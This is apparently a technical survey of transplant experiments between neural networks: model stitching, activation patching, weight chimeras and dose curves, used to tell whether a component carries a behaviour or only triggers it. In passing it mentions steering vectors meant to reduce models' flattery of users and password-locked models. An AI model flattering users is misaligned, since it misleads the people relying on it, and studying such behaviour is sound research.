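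In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (ICML 2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu first stitched together ResNet-18 image classifiers. The recipients had learned to recognize grey handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, on which they scored 99.0%. The donor had learned to name the colour of images that contained no digits. The researchers trained and tested the adapter on these plain colour images, with each colour assigned to one digit class. The stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tested, although its input contained no digits.

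They then did without a donor network. For each class they drew one random vector with the dimensions of a real activation, then made thousands of examples by adding noise to it. With an adapter trained on these noise clusters, an MNIST recipient classified new examples as accurately as it had classified real images. In another experiment they stitched an MNIST network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. The donor and recipient both represented a 7 as a 7, so the adapter must have supplied the shift.

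The larger experiments used ResNet-50 networks, with one run for each pair. One network was trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which altered textures force a network to rely on shape. Another was trained to recognize ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs. The table gives the top-1 accuracy, in percent, when the adapter comes just before each block of the recipient or just before its output layer.

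| Donor and recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer | Recipient alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

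The last column gives the recipient's accuracy on its own task, except that the Stylized network's 60.2% is its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. In the birdsong row, the stitched network is more accurate than the recipient only when the two networks are joined just before the output layer, where almost nothing of the recipient remains. The ImageNet donor had already separated the ten classes, and the adapter assigned a bird species to each.

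Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to how well the donor's activations cluster. When they added more noise around the random vectors, the clusters overlapped and accuracy fell. The Stylized network separates its own classes less well, which may be why it failed as a donor. A failure can also mean that training didn't find a good adapter. The researchers trained each of these adapters for only 20 passes through the data and did not tune the settings.

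Penalizing large adapter weights didn't solve the problem. With a mild penalty, a network trained on colours still gave at least 99.9% accuracy when stitched into a network trained on digits. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy at some layers, but also stopped the colour network from working properly when stitched to itself. Restricting W to a rotation, as in Procrustes alignment, gives the adapter less freedom, but a rotation can still match ten perpendicular directions to ten others in any order.

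### Making the adapter a fair translator

One remedy is to train the adapter without the task labels. Instead, it learns to reproduce the recipient's own activations by minimizing the average of

|Wa_D + b − a_R|²,

where a_D and a_R are the donor's and recipient's activations on the same input. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues for this method. It found that adapters trained on the task can produce activations far outside the recipient's normal range that still give good scores. Similarity measured in this way failed basic checks, such as identifying which layers of two networks with the same architecture correspond.

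Matching activations can also fail when the networks share information, because the formula penalizes errors equally in all directions, whether or not the recipient uses them. In *Model Stitching* (2023), adapters trained on the task reached nearly 90% accuracy even between distant layers. Adapters trained to match activations couldn't reach high accuracy, even with 30 passes through the data instead of four. A failed transplant through an activation-matched adapter is therefore weak evidence that the donor lacks the behaviour.

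Training the adapter on multiplication questions creates a problem for transplants that doesn't arise when the aim is only to compare two networks. The adapter learns to turn the donor's correct product into the recipient's wrong guess, because the guess is part of a_R, so the transplant removes the content it was meant to deliver. The experimenter should instead fit the adapter on data that doesn't involve the behaviour, freeze it, and then test the transplant on multiplication. The fitting data still needs to contain numbers, such as dates and prices. Otherwise the directions that represent digits hardly vary, and the adapter can't learn to translate them.

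The closest test of fitting an adapter on separate data is in a 2025 preprint by Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (revised June 2026). For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same donor activations as the original. The recipient may still respond to the two images very differently if it relies on features that the donor's activations don't capture. They train the adapter to reproduce the recipient's responses to the altered images, then test it on ordinary images. If the networks rely on different features, the adapter learns the wrong translation and the stitched network's outputs no longer match the recipient's.

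Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 photographs. One donor had learned to use a coloured pixel that revealed the class. Ordinary stitching into a network trained without such pixels gave high agreement in the deep layers, whether the adapter was trained on labels, the recipient's output probabilities or its activations. Matching activations alone therefore did not expose the difference between the networks. With the altered images, agreement quickly fell to chance for adapters trained on the recipient's outputs or activations. It stayed high for adapters trained on labels, because an altered image keeps the label of its original and the donor barely distinguishes the two.

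A second experiment used revealing pixels that neither network had encountered before. Ordinary adapters learned to use them, while adapters fitted on the altered images relied on them much less and often not at all. The main results also held for other image classifiers, including transformers, though adapters that matched the recipient's outputs still used the new pixels to some extent. Nobody has shown that the method works for language models. The method measures agreement with the recipient, so a transplant meant to change the recipient's answers would need a separate measure of success.

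Whatever the fitting method, each negative donor needs its own adapter, trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The donors should include clustered noise if adapter training uses any task labels. The shifted-label test is also worth running, because an adapter that can make the recipient give the product plus one can also make it give the product.

### When a negative donor works partly

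Suppose the recipient scores 10%, matched shams raise it to 25%, a layer from the recipe donor raises it to 50%, and the real donor's layer raises it to 70%. The real donor scores 90%. Disturbance can account for 15 of the 60 points gained, and properties that a trained network can have even if it cannot multiply can account for another 25. Only the remaining 20 points depend on a difference between the two donors. The recovery fraction is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.50 with the recipe donor's result as the baseline, compared with 0.75 when the baseline is the recipient's original score.

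The experimenter should credit the real donor's skill only with the gain above the best negative donor, provided that the negative donor has passed the tests for absence. If the negative donor has a latent ability to multiply, its 50% may include transplanted skill, and subtracting it would understate the real donor's contribution. The experimenter should then repeat the comparison with an earlier checkpoint or a more distant donor.

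Subtraction also assumes that the two layers help with the same questions for the same reason. If the recipient solves one set of questions with the recipe layer and a largely different set with the real donor's layer, the real donor's contribution may be much more than 20 points. The experimenter should therefore report how many questions each transplant solves that the other does not, and how many both solve.

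## Donors that perform the behaviour in a recognisably different way

Even a gain that no negative donor reproduces may come from a trigger that only the real donor acquired. To test for this, the experimenter can use two donors that perform the behaviour differently. Suppose one donor multiplies well but sometimes forgets to carry, while another carries reliably but sometimes loses a leading digit. The experimenter copies the same layer from each donor into the same recipient. If the recipient makes the mistakes of whichever donor supplied the layer, the layer's content has shaped how the recipient multiplies. If the layer only triggers the recipient's own ability, the recipient should make the same kinds of mistakes with either layer as it does when a better prompt brings out the skill without a transplant.

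A measurable peculiarity like the forgotten carries is a donor-specific signature.

### Two precedents from biology

In mammals, a small part of the brain called the suprachiasmatic nucleus keeps the daily rhythm of activity. Macmillan's *The Brain Clock Can Be Transplanted*, a textbook figure, describes a hamster whose 24.5-hour rhythm disappeared when researchers removed this nucleus. They then implanted the same tissue from the fetus of a mutant strain with a 19-hour rhythm, and the hamster's rhythm returned with the donor's period. In the original experiments, published in 1990, the restored rhythm always had the donor's period, whichever strains supplied and received the tissue.

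If the graft had only restarted a clock elsewhere in the host's brain, the rhythm should have had the host's period, so the graft must have supplied the period. It did not supply the activity, since the host still woke and ran with its own brain and muscles. A signature is evidence only about the feature it measures, which here is the period.

A graft from an amphibian embryo behaved more like a trigger. The graft came from the organizer, a region of the early embryo that can make cells around it form neural tissue when transplanted into another embryo. In the 1930s, embryologists killed organizer tissue before transplanting it and found that it still induced neural tissue. A dead graft can't form any tissue, so the host's cells must have formed it. But killing a cell doesn't destroy all its molecules, and those that remained could have carried some information to the host's cells about what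 to form. Similarly, an added direction computes nothing by itself but can hold some information.

### Permissive and instructive causes

Biologists distinguish permissive causes, which a process needs but which don't determine its form, from instructive causes, which do. The transplanted clock was an instructive cause of the rhythm's period, while the killed organizer looks more like a permissive cause. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott defends an analysis of this distinction based on causal specificity, a concept from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, a cause is specific if its different states produce different effects. A radio's tuning dial, which selects among many stations, is more specific than its power switch, which only turns the sound on or off.

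We can express a transplant's specificity in bits. Suppose an experimenter uses two donors equally often. The choice of donor and the recipient's manner share one bit of information if the recipient's manner always matches the donor's, and none if the recipient behaves the same way with either donor. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat, 2019) argues that Calcott relies too heavily on one aspect of Woodward's analysis and proposes a measure that partly duplicates another. Calcott replies that Bourrat's formal measures are unclear and poorly motivated. Their disagreement matters little for an experiment with two donors and a clear result.

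A radio's dial determines which station we hear but contains no music, and a transplanted direction could similarly select among several ways of multiplying that the recipient already has. The experimenter should therefore check whether the unmodified recipient can reproduce each donor's manner of multiplying under some prompt. If it can, a match with the donor's manner shows that the transplant selected that manner, but the recipient may still have done all the multiplying.

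### Chimeras made from two training runs

In an unreviewed preprint, Truong applied this test to pairs of independently trained networks. They were tiny one-layer transformers that learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 59 (the remainder after dividing the result by 59). Such networks first memorize their training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking.

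Networks that start from different random weights learn to solve this task with different internal waves. Each network represents a number as a list of values, called an embedding, and these values rise and fall as the numbers increase. A network's power spectrum shows how strong each frequency is, so it partly describes the circuit that performs the arithmetic. Truong trained 32 networks on each task and compared their spectra on a scale where identical spectra score 1. No pair reached 0.9, and the average was between 0.18 and 0.20.

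This signature has to be measured differently for each task. The waves of a multiplication network appear only when the numbers are arranged as successive powers of a suitable number modulo 59. Two artificial multiplication circuits with different frequencies had a similarity of 0.9998 when the numbers were in their ordinary order, but 0 when they were arranged as powers.

To make a chimera, Truong took two networks, A and B, that had not yet grokked, and wrote each network's weights as a length r times a direction u. The chimera combined the length of one with the direction of the other and then continued training. Its final circuit was scored by

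lean = similarity to B's final circuit − similarity to A's final circuit,

so a negative lean means that the chimera ended up more like A. The table shows the average over ten pairs of networks for each task.

| Chimera's starting weights | Lean, addition | Lean, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's length | −0.719 | −0.719 |
| A's direction, average of both lengths | −0.707 | −0.736 |
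| B's direction, A's length | +0.478 | +0.725 |
| Random direction, at the same angle to A's as B's is | −0.031 | −0.051 |

All 40 chimeras that exchanged lengths or directions ended with a circuit closer to that of the parent that supplied the direction. This result hardly changed when the optimizer kept the running averages from either parent instead of starting afresh. Length had a weaker influence, moving the time of grokking about 30% of the way towards that of the parent that supplied it.

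The 40 out of 40 is less surprising than it sounds. The chimera with B's direction and A's length has the weights

r_A u_B = (r_A / r_B) θ_B,

which are B's weights θ_B multiplied by a single number. It is the whole donor, scaled up or down, and the recipient contributes nothing but its length. The result therefore shows that rescaling a half-trained network didn't change which circuit it went on to form. It says little about whether a component carries a behaviour into a recipient that keeps working parts of its own.

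The random directions show that the angle of the change can't explain why chimeras became like B. But they didn't produce the negative lean we would expect from a trigger, which would leave the recipient to form its own circuit. The circuits that formed after random changes were on average no closer to A's than to B's, so these changes seem to have erased the recipient's way of performing the behaviour too.

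Truong came closer to a component transplant by exchanging the direction of one group of weights at a time, in three pairs of networks per task. The attention, feed-forward and output weights each shifted the final circuit towards the network they came from, with leans of about 0.6 for addition and 0.29 to 0.45 for multiplication. For addition, exchanging these groups together gave a lean of only 0.145, which Truong does not explain. Exchanging the embedding is uninformative because the spectrum is calculated from the embedding. The same concern applies to the whole-network chimeras, although their embeddings changed during the training that followed.

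### A switch between two circuits

Truong also turned the recipient's direction gradually towards the donor's while keeping its length fixed. With φ for the angle between the two directions, the direction at a fraction t of the way is

u(t) = [sin((1 − t)φ) u_A + sin(tφ) u_B] / sin φ.

This interpolation follows the arc between the two directions, whereas a straight-line average would have shortened the weights by up to 29% at the midpoint. The final circuits did not blend gradually, since on average 82–88% of the change in lean occurred within a single coarse-grid step, which covered a quarter of the arc.

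Recipients with long weight vectors switched to the donor's circuit when t was between 0.24 and 0.44, while those with short weight vectors switched when t was between 0.64 and 0.89. Weight vectors get shorter as these networks approach grokking, so Truong concludes that a recipient far from grokking is easier to overwrite.

Another possible explanation is that the switch came early because the donor was further along, rather than because the recipient was far behind. Truong chose pairs with large differences in length, so a recipient with long weights generally had a donor with short ones, which was closer to grokking. The groups were also uneven. The reported permutation probabilities correspond to splits of 2 and 8 pairs for addition (1/45) and 3 and 7 for multiplication (1/120).

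All these networks kept training after the implant, and neither parent had learned the task when Truong combined them. The experiments therefore show how a starting point affects the solution that training finds. Most transplants copy an already trained component and test the recipient immediately. A signature that follows the donor in one kind of experiment may not follow it in the other.

### Detecting a signature before transplanting it

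The experimenter first needs a measurement that can tell the donors apart. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, a companion preprint, attempted this with five small classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in random seed. For each donor and recipient, the researchers found the rotation that best matched the donor's activations to the recipient's, and used it to translate the donor's output layer. They applied the translated layer to the recipient's activations, subtracted each image's mean score from its ten output scores, and averaged each of the ten scores over the images of each digit. The resulting 10 × 10 table, scaled to a length of 1, is the donor's fingerprint.

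The researchers made a template fingerprint from 1,000 images and a query fingerprint from 1,000 different images. They subtracted the recipient's average template across all donors from both, then assigned the query to the nearest template. This identified the right donor in all 20 pairs of donor and recipient, whereas guessing would be right 25% of the time. With five donors there are 120 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value was 1/120, the lowest possible. Fingerprints made only from the accuracy on each digit identified 25% of donors, no better than guessing, so those accuracies couldn't explain the result.

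In an earlier version, the researchers subtracted an average that included the query. Correcting this reduced the smallest margin between the right donor and its nearest rival only slightly, from 0.884 to 0.862. But including the query could make a weak signature look strong, so the average should come from the template images alone.

The differences between the donors were small. Without the subtraction, the nearest wrong template was typically only 0.006 further away than the right one, on a scale where identical fingerprints are 0 apart and unrelated ones are 1 apart. A transplant that disturbs the recipient's output even slightly could hide differences this small.

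*Beyond Coordinate Gauge* separates three claims about a signature. A signature is detectable if a measurement can recover it, transplantable if it can still be found after being moved into another network, and causally persistent if it keeps influencing the recipient when training resumes. The fingerprint experiment supports only detectability, because the researchers measured with the donor's output layer and never followed a transplant. Even if a transplant carries the skill, a detectable signature may not appear in the recipient, because the recipient's later layers can use the donor's result but overwrite the donor's way of performing the behaviour. Finding the signature is therefore stronger evidence that the component carries the behaviour than failing to find it is that the component only triggers it.

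### Crossing several donors with several recipients

With one recipient, the experimenter can't tell whether an unusual result comes from the donor or from that particular pairing. A crossed design puts the part from every donor into every recipient and records a signature score E_ij for donor i and recipient j. It then splits each score into four parts:

E_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij.

Here μ is the overall average, α_i is the effect of donor i, β_j is the effect of recipient j, and γ_ij is what remains for that pair. The donor effects and the recipient effects each sum to zero.

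In this invented example, the score is the percentage of wrong products that a forgotten carry explains.

| Layer from | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 | Average | Donor's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 74 | 65 | 59 | 66 | 85 |
| Donor B | 47 | 41 | 38 | 42 | 50 |
| Donor C | 32 | 29 | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| Average | 51 | 45 | 39 | 45 | |

The overall average is μ = 45. Subtracting it from the row averages gives donor effects of +21, −3 and −18, and subtracting it from the column averages gives recipient effects of +6, 0 and −6. For donor A in recipient 1, the predicted score is 45 + 21 + 6 = 72. The actual score is 74, so the remainder is γ = 2. The other eight remainders are all 2 or −1.

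Summing the squared effects over all the cells shows how much of the variation comes from donors and how much from recipients. Each donor effect applies to three cells, so donors account for 3 × (21² + 3² + 18²) = 2,322. Recipients account for 3 × (6² + 0² + 6²) = 216 and the remainders for 18. The total is 2,556, so donors explain 91% of the variation. If the layer had only triggered each recipient's own way of multiplying, every row would have been roughly 51, 45 and 39, and donors would have explained almost nothing.

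Donor effects should match the donors' own scores as well as being large, because one donor's layer might produce a large effect by damaging the recipients in a way that makes them omit carries. Here the donors' scores lie 35, 0 and −35 points from their average, and the best-fitting slope of donor effect against donor score is (35 × 21 + 35 × 18)/(35² + 35²) = 0.56. The recipients took on a little more than half of the differences between the donors.

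A large γ may mean that the manner depends on the particular pairing, perhaps because a donor's layer is compatible with only one recipient, or it may just be noise. To tell which, the experimenter needs to repeat each cell, for instance with several sets of questions. These repeats don't add donors, though. A permutation test has to reassign the donor labels in the same way for every recipient, so with three donors the p-value can't be lower than 1/6.

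If the same networks serve as both donors and recipients, the experimenter should leave out the diagonal cells, which are self-transplants. Row and column averages then no longer give the donor and recipient effects directly, so the experimenter has to estimate them by least squares. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* fitted the formula this way to 20 pairs of networks, though its scores measured how imperfectly the rotation aligned each pair rather than a signature. Donor and recipient effects explained 75.5% of the variance, but part of this fit was guaranteed because the formula has 9 free parameters for 20 scores. When the researchers predicted each pair's score from the other pairs, the error was 1.5 times as large as for the fitted pairs.

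### Donor activations from a different problem

Activation patching allows a closer match between donors because activations change with the input. The same donor can be run on another problem with the same format and difficulty, so that almost only the content differs. Suppose the recipient is multiplying 127 × 463 and the experimenter patches in activations from a donor multiplying 212 × 304. If the activations carry the answer, the recipient should output 64,448. If they only trigger multiplication, it should output 58,801, the right answer to its own problem. As with any activation patch, an output of 64,448 wouldn't show that the patched layer computed the answer.

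Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran a version of this control on one model with 500 million parameters and 32 word problems. The donor was the model reasoning step by step, and the recipient was the same model answering directly. They patched the outputs of selected attention heads just before the recipient answered. With activations from the same problem, the average distance between the recipient's and donor's next-word probabilities fell from 0.387 to 0.242, on a scale from 0 to 0.693. Activations from a different problem also helped, but less, and random activations did not reproduce the improvement.

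Copying the right answer can't explain the gain from another problem's activations, so at least part of the effect looks like a trigger. The additional gain from the same problem's activations could come from their content. But Dura and colleagues selected the heads separately for each problem by how well they moved the recipient towards its target. For each head, the search could choose among real activations from several classes of word, but the control had only one random vector. They also compared the recipient only with the reasoning run for its own problem, so their score doesn't measure whether the recipient moved towards the other problem's answer.

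*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) used matched donors on a larger scale, in nine mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of such a model, a router scores a set of small sub-networks, called experts, and activates those with the highest scores. The models judged whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. Donor and recipient were again the same model, reading different solutions. Du and colleagues measured the model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct" as a margin, M.

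They first exchanged activations within 290 pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with a correct step and one with an error. The effect of the exchange is

T = ½ × [(change in M for the correct step) − (change in M for the erroneous step)].

Suppose M is −2 for the correct step and +2 for the erroneous one. If a patch leaves the model with no preference in either case, both margins move to 0, so T = ½ × [2 − (−2)] = 2. This looks like strong transfer even though the donor's content made no difference.

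To measure the influence of content, Du and colleagues kept the recipient's text fixed and patched in activations from two solutions to another problem, matched where possible for the type and position of the error. They then calculated

D = M with the erroneous donor − M with the correct donor.

In the example above, both donors give a margin of 0, so D = 0.

The two measures gave different results in the real models. Replacing the router's scores in all layers changed the judgment in all nine models, and by more than random changes of the same length, but D was clearly positive only in GPT-OSS-20B. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a bigger T, but its D was −0.005, with an interval from −0.039 to 0.029. A simple classifier could read correctness from the router's scores in all eight models that Du and colleagues tested. A patch can therefore contain the relevant information and change the behaviour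 without that information causing the change.

D was sensitive enough to detect an effect when Du and colleagues patched the residual stream at a single layer and the last word position. It was positive for both correct and erroneous recipient steps in eight of the nine models. Because correct and erroneous steps may also differ in wording, they compared donors with the same correctness label but different wording. The effect of correctness exceeded this placebo in six of eight eligible models, but in the model OLMoE a substantial part of D was associated with the wording.

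### Signatures that are only style

The crossed design has a similar weakness, because a recipient can adopt a donor's style without its method. One donor may lay out its multiplication in columns and another in sentences. If the recipient copies its donor's layout, the transplant carried that convention, but the recipient may still have done the multiplication itself. Conventions and skills can separate, as they did in Loos and Eberle's patches.

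A better signature is a peculiarity in the steps that produce the answer. The frequencies in Truong's networks come close to this, because the networks compute with them. For multiplication, the experimenter could train each donor on a different false fact. Donor A learns that 7 × 8 = 54, and donor B learns the correct 56 but also learns that 6 × 9 = 52. A recipient with donor A's layer should give 11,554 for 107 × 108, where the correct answer is 11,556. For 170 × 108 it should give 18,340 instead of 18,360, because the same mistake occurs in the tens column. A habit of ending answers with a particular digit wouldn't produce both errors.

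If the recipient makes these errors, the layer has supplied the false fact or something that leads to it. The recipient may still do the carrying and addition itself, which would make this a mixed case. Each of those steps needs its own signature, such as a planted error in carrying.

A planted fact can also mislead if the donor learned to multiply first and acquired the false fact in later training, because the two may sit in different weights. A transplant could then carry one without the other. It is safer to include the false fact from the start of the donor's training in multiplication. The experimenter should also remove the part from the donor to see whether the accuracy and the peculiar errors disappear together.

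Donors should have similar overall accuracy, or recipients may differ only because one donor's layer helps more than another's. The experimenter should choose the signature before the transplant, confirm it on new questions and in donors trained from several random seeds, and check that no simple prompt produces it in the unmodified recipient. Planting a false fact in the donor, such as 7 × 8 = 54, makes this last check easier to pass, since the unmodified recipient is unlikely to give that answer.

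## Varying how much is transplanted

A donor's peculiar mistakes may appear in the recipient after a transplant of one layer, or only after a transplant of ten. An experimenter can repeat the transplant with different amounts of the donor, called doses, and plot the recipient's score against the dose. The height at which this curve levels off helps to tell a trigger from a carrier, and is a much better guide than the curve's shape.

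### More parts or more strength

One way to raise the dose is to transplant more parts, which may be layers, parameters or dimensions of an activation. This tests how widely the behaviour is spread across the donor. The other way is to transplant the same part more strongly. For weights, this means moving the recipient a fraction t of the way towards the donor,

θ(t) = θ_R + tΔ,

where Δ is again the difference between the donor's and recipient's weights. Nothing changes at t = 0, t = 1 is the full transplant, and larger values overshoot the donor. For an added direction, t is the number that multiplies it. Varying t tests how hard a push the recipient needs. If t = 0.5 produces the whole behaviour, half of the content may still not be enough, because all of the content is present at half its size.

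The effect of a transplant depends on which parameters are transplanted as well as how many. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* found that transplanting two layers near the output can disturb the recipient more than transplanting two in the middle. Transplanting more parameters may also achieve little if they are the wrong ones. In the sparse grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues, random regions did far worse than learned regions a hundredth of their size.

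### Running the experiment

The experimenter should decide the order for adding parts before seeing any scores. The order might run from input to output, or from the parts that differ most between donor and recipient to those that differ least. Each dose should include every part in the smaller doses, so that any change in the score comes from the latest addition. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* recommends registering the main outcome of a transplant experiment in advance, which here could be the score at one stated dose.

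Adding layers in a single order can mislead when they depend on each other. Suppose the recipient can multiply only after receiving layers 5, 6 and 7. If the experimenter adds layers from front to back, the whole gain appears with layer 7, and layers 5 and 6 seem useless. In the reverse order, the whole gain appears with layer 5. The experimenter can correct for this by repeating the series in perhaps 20 random orders and averaging the gain from adding each layer. The average over all possible orders is the layer's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors. Here it assigns each of the three layers a third of the gain. The experimenter should also plot each order separately, because averaging jumps that occur at different doses produces a smooth curve.

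The sham transplant needs to be run at every dose too, because disturbance usually grows with the dose and a sham matched at a small dose is too weak a comparison for a large one. In the preprint *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026), an independent researcher, compared added directions with at least five random directions of the same length at each strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared vectors meant to make models flatter users less with ten random vectors. On Gemma, the vectors for critical roles stood out from the random ones at a strength of 1,000 and most clearly at 2,000, so a test at a much lower strength could have missed their effect.

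Comparing two conditions at only one strength can even reverse the result. Pinto steered models in ordinary chat and as agents, which use tools over several steps, and divided the effect on the agent by the effect in chat. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio was 0.07 at one strength and 1.11 at another. In all five combinations of model and behaviour that Pinto could score, it was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same height in both settings, but rose at different strengths. Gemma-3-12B, for example, reached half its maximum effect as an agent at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. The same could happen with a real and a negative donor. If the real donor's part does better at t = 0.5, the negative donor's part may only need a higher t, so the experimenter should compare the highest scores that each can reach.

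At every dose, the experimenter should also measure abilities unrelated to the behaviour, such as general knowledge and predicting ordinary text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that directions for most personas had their largest effect at low to moderate strengths, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily as strength increased. Scores from damaged models can distort a fitted curve. In one of Pinto's cases, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about 0 at 43, after its text had broken down. The agent's halfway point was 20.4 units above the one for chat according to the fitted curve, but 3.6 units below it according to the raw scores. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions. The experimenter should set any rule for excluding damaged doses before the experiment and apply it to the shams as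 well.

Doubling the number of transplanted layers at each step (1, 2, 4, 8) covers a wide range in few runs. If the score jumps between two steps, testing numbers between them can locate the jump more precisely. For interpolation strength, Truong repeatedly halved the interval that contained the jump, and three extra runs reduced its width from 1/4 to 1/32 of the distance between the networks. Halving works only if the score crosses the threshold once.

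### What each reading predicts

If the transplant is a trigger, a small amount is often enough to produce the behaviour. The score rises early and then stays at the recipient's own ceiling, the best score it can reach without the donor. If the transplant is a carrier, the score should keep rising towards the donor's as more of the content is transplanted. These are only the typical cases, as the table shows.

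| What the transplanted parts do | Score as parts are added | Where it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the behaviour, and any one of them is enough | Rises early | At the recipient's ceiling |
| Trigger the behaviour only when all are present | Stays low, then jumps | At the recipient's ceiling |
| Carry separate pieces, such as single multiplication facts | Rises gradually | Near the donor's score |
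| Carry steps of one calculation, all of them needed | Stays low, then jumps | Near the donor's score |

The shape depends strongly on how the parts combine. Suppose 3 of a donor's 12 layers matter, and the experimenter copies 6 layers at random. The chance of copying all three is C(9, 3)/C(12, 6) = 84/924, or 1/11, and the chance of copying at least one is 10/11. The behaviour therefore appears in about 9% of such transplants if the recipient needs all three layers, and in about 91% if any one is enough. The calculation is the same whether the layers contain a multiplication algorithm or a signal to start multiplying.

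Experiments have produced sudden jumps and early peaks that do not fit the simple predictions. In Truong's grokking networks, the transfer was switch-like even though it was specific to the donor. Added directions contain little content, but their effects can follow differently shaped curves within one model. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested directions for five traits. For two of them, the effect grew steadily until the output collapsed, and for another two, stronger steering only suppressed the model's usual behaviour. For the fifth, eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse and high strengths produced a new, stable behaviour. Neither the length of a direction nor how well it had predicted the trait explained which curve appeared.

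The height of the plateau is more informative, with some limits. A pure trigger can't lift the recipient above its true ceiling, but the measured ceiling may be too low if the search for latent capacity missed something. A carrier can level off below the donor's score if the recipient's other layers use it poorly. Transplanting the weights of every layer turns the recipient into the donor, so a complete curve always ends at the donor's score, and a trigger's plateau at the recipient's ceiling can only appear earlier in the curve. If donor and recipient have the same ceiling, the plateau can't distinguish a carrier from a trigger, although using a weaker donor, such as an earlier checkpoint, may help.

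### Two identical curves

Suppose two groups copy increasing numbers of layers from a donor that solves 90% of multiplication problems. They use different recipients but get the same curve when they plot the percentage of problems the recipient solves against the number of layers copied.

| Layers copied | Real transplant, both groups | Sham, first group | Sham, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
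| 2 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 62 | 49 | 9 |
| 8 | 69 | 58 | 7 |
| 12 | 70 | 60 | 4 |

In both groups, the curve for real transplants jumps between two and four layers and levels off at 70%, so R = 0.75 for each. In the first group, the curve for sham transplants also jumps at that dose and reaches 60%, so disturbance accounts for up to 50 points of the 60-point gain. That group's recipient also scores 72% with no transplant when the prompt contains worked examples, slightly better than with the transplant. These results suggest that the transplant in the first group triggers the behaviour rather than carrying it.

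The second group's sham transplants only harm the recipient, and no prompt or trained vector raises its score above 15%. If the donor still scores 90% under the same conditions, the transplant recovers (70 − 15)/(90 − 15) = 0.73 of the remaining gap. The copied layers probably supply something this recipient lacks. A highly specific trigger, like the password for a locked model, could produce the same scores, so the second group should test whether the recipient makes the donor's characteristic mistakes at doses of four or more layers.

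### Month arithmetic

The dose curve in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* shows why the choice of parts matters as much as their number. The recipient, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 36.3% on 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" It made no errors when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but many on larger sums. The two donors were copies of it fine-tuned on sums up to 24. One was trained on the correct answers and scored 71.9%. The other was trained only to arrange its internal record of the two numbers in a more regular pattern, and scored 73.3%.

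Earlier research found that the model represents numbers as positions on circles. A circle with a period of 10, for example, places 3, 13 and 23 at the same point. Each circle lies in a two-dimensional Fourier plane of the activations. Fine-tuning had made the circles sharper in both donors, so in theory these planes should hold the improvement. But patching the donors' values in the planes for the month and the offset, 14 dimensions in all, into the base model at layer 18 raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching 14 random dimensions had just as little effect.

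For every question, they then subtracted the recipient's activation at the last token from the donor's, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the two models differed most. They patched the first k of these, so each larger set contains the smaller ones. The order of the directions doesn't depend on the scores, but the researchers derived the directions from the same questions they used for testing. The table gives the recovery fraction in brackets.

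| Dimensions patched | Donor trained on answers | Donor trained on the pattern | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% (0.50) | 49.2% (0.35) | 36.4% |
| 2 | 52.1% (0.44) | 49.8% (0.36) | 36.4% |
| 4 | 57.3% (0.59) | 53.7% (0.47) | 36.4% |
| 8 | 61.3% (0.70) | 59.8% (0.64) | 36.5% |
| 16 | 65.5% (0.82) | 68.9% (0.88) | 36.5% |
| 32 | 68.4% (0.90) | 71.7% (0.96) | 36.7% |
| 64 | 71.3% (0.98) | 73.0% (0.99) | 37.2% |

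The 91–94% that the paper reports for 16 dimensions, a share of total accuracy, corresponds to 82–88% of the gap.

One dimension produced a third to a half of the gain, and the rest required dozens more dimensions. Every dose in the table exceeds 44.4%, the base model's score with the best prompt containing worked examples. This suggests that the transplant does more than trigger the behaviour, although the early rise might point to a trigger. No constant vector was trained, so the recipient's ceiling could be higher than 44.4%.

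Reaching the donors' scores is unsurprising, because fine-tuning had changed only one early layer in each donor, so every layer after the patch was already identical in donor and recipient. A patch that copied most of the difference at layer 18 was almost certain to reproduce the donor's answer. The curve therefore measures how many dimensions the difference occupies at that layer. In the second donor's weights, the same difference was a small update to layer 4, with about 55,000 trained parameters.

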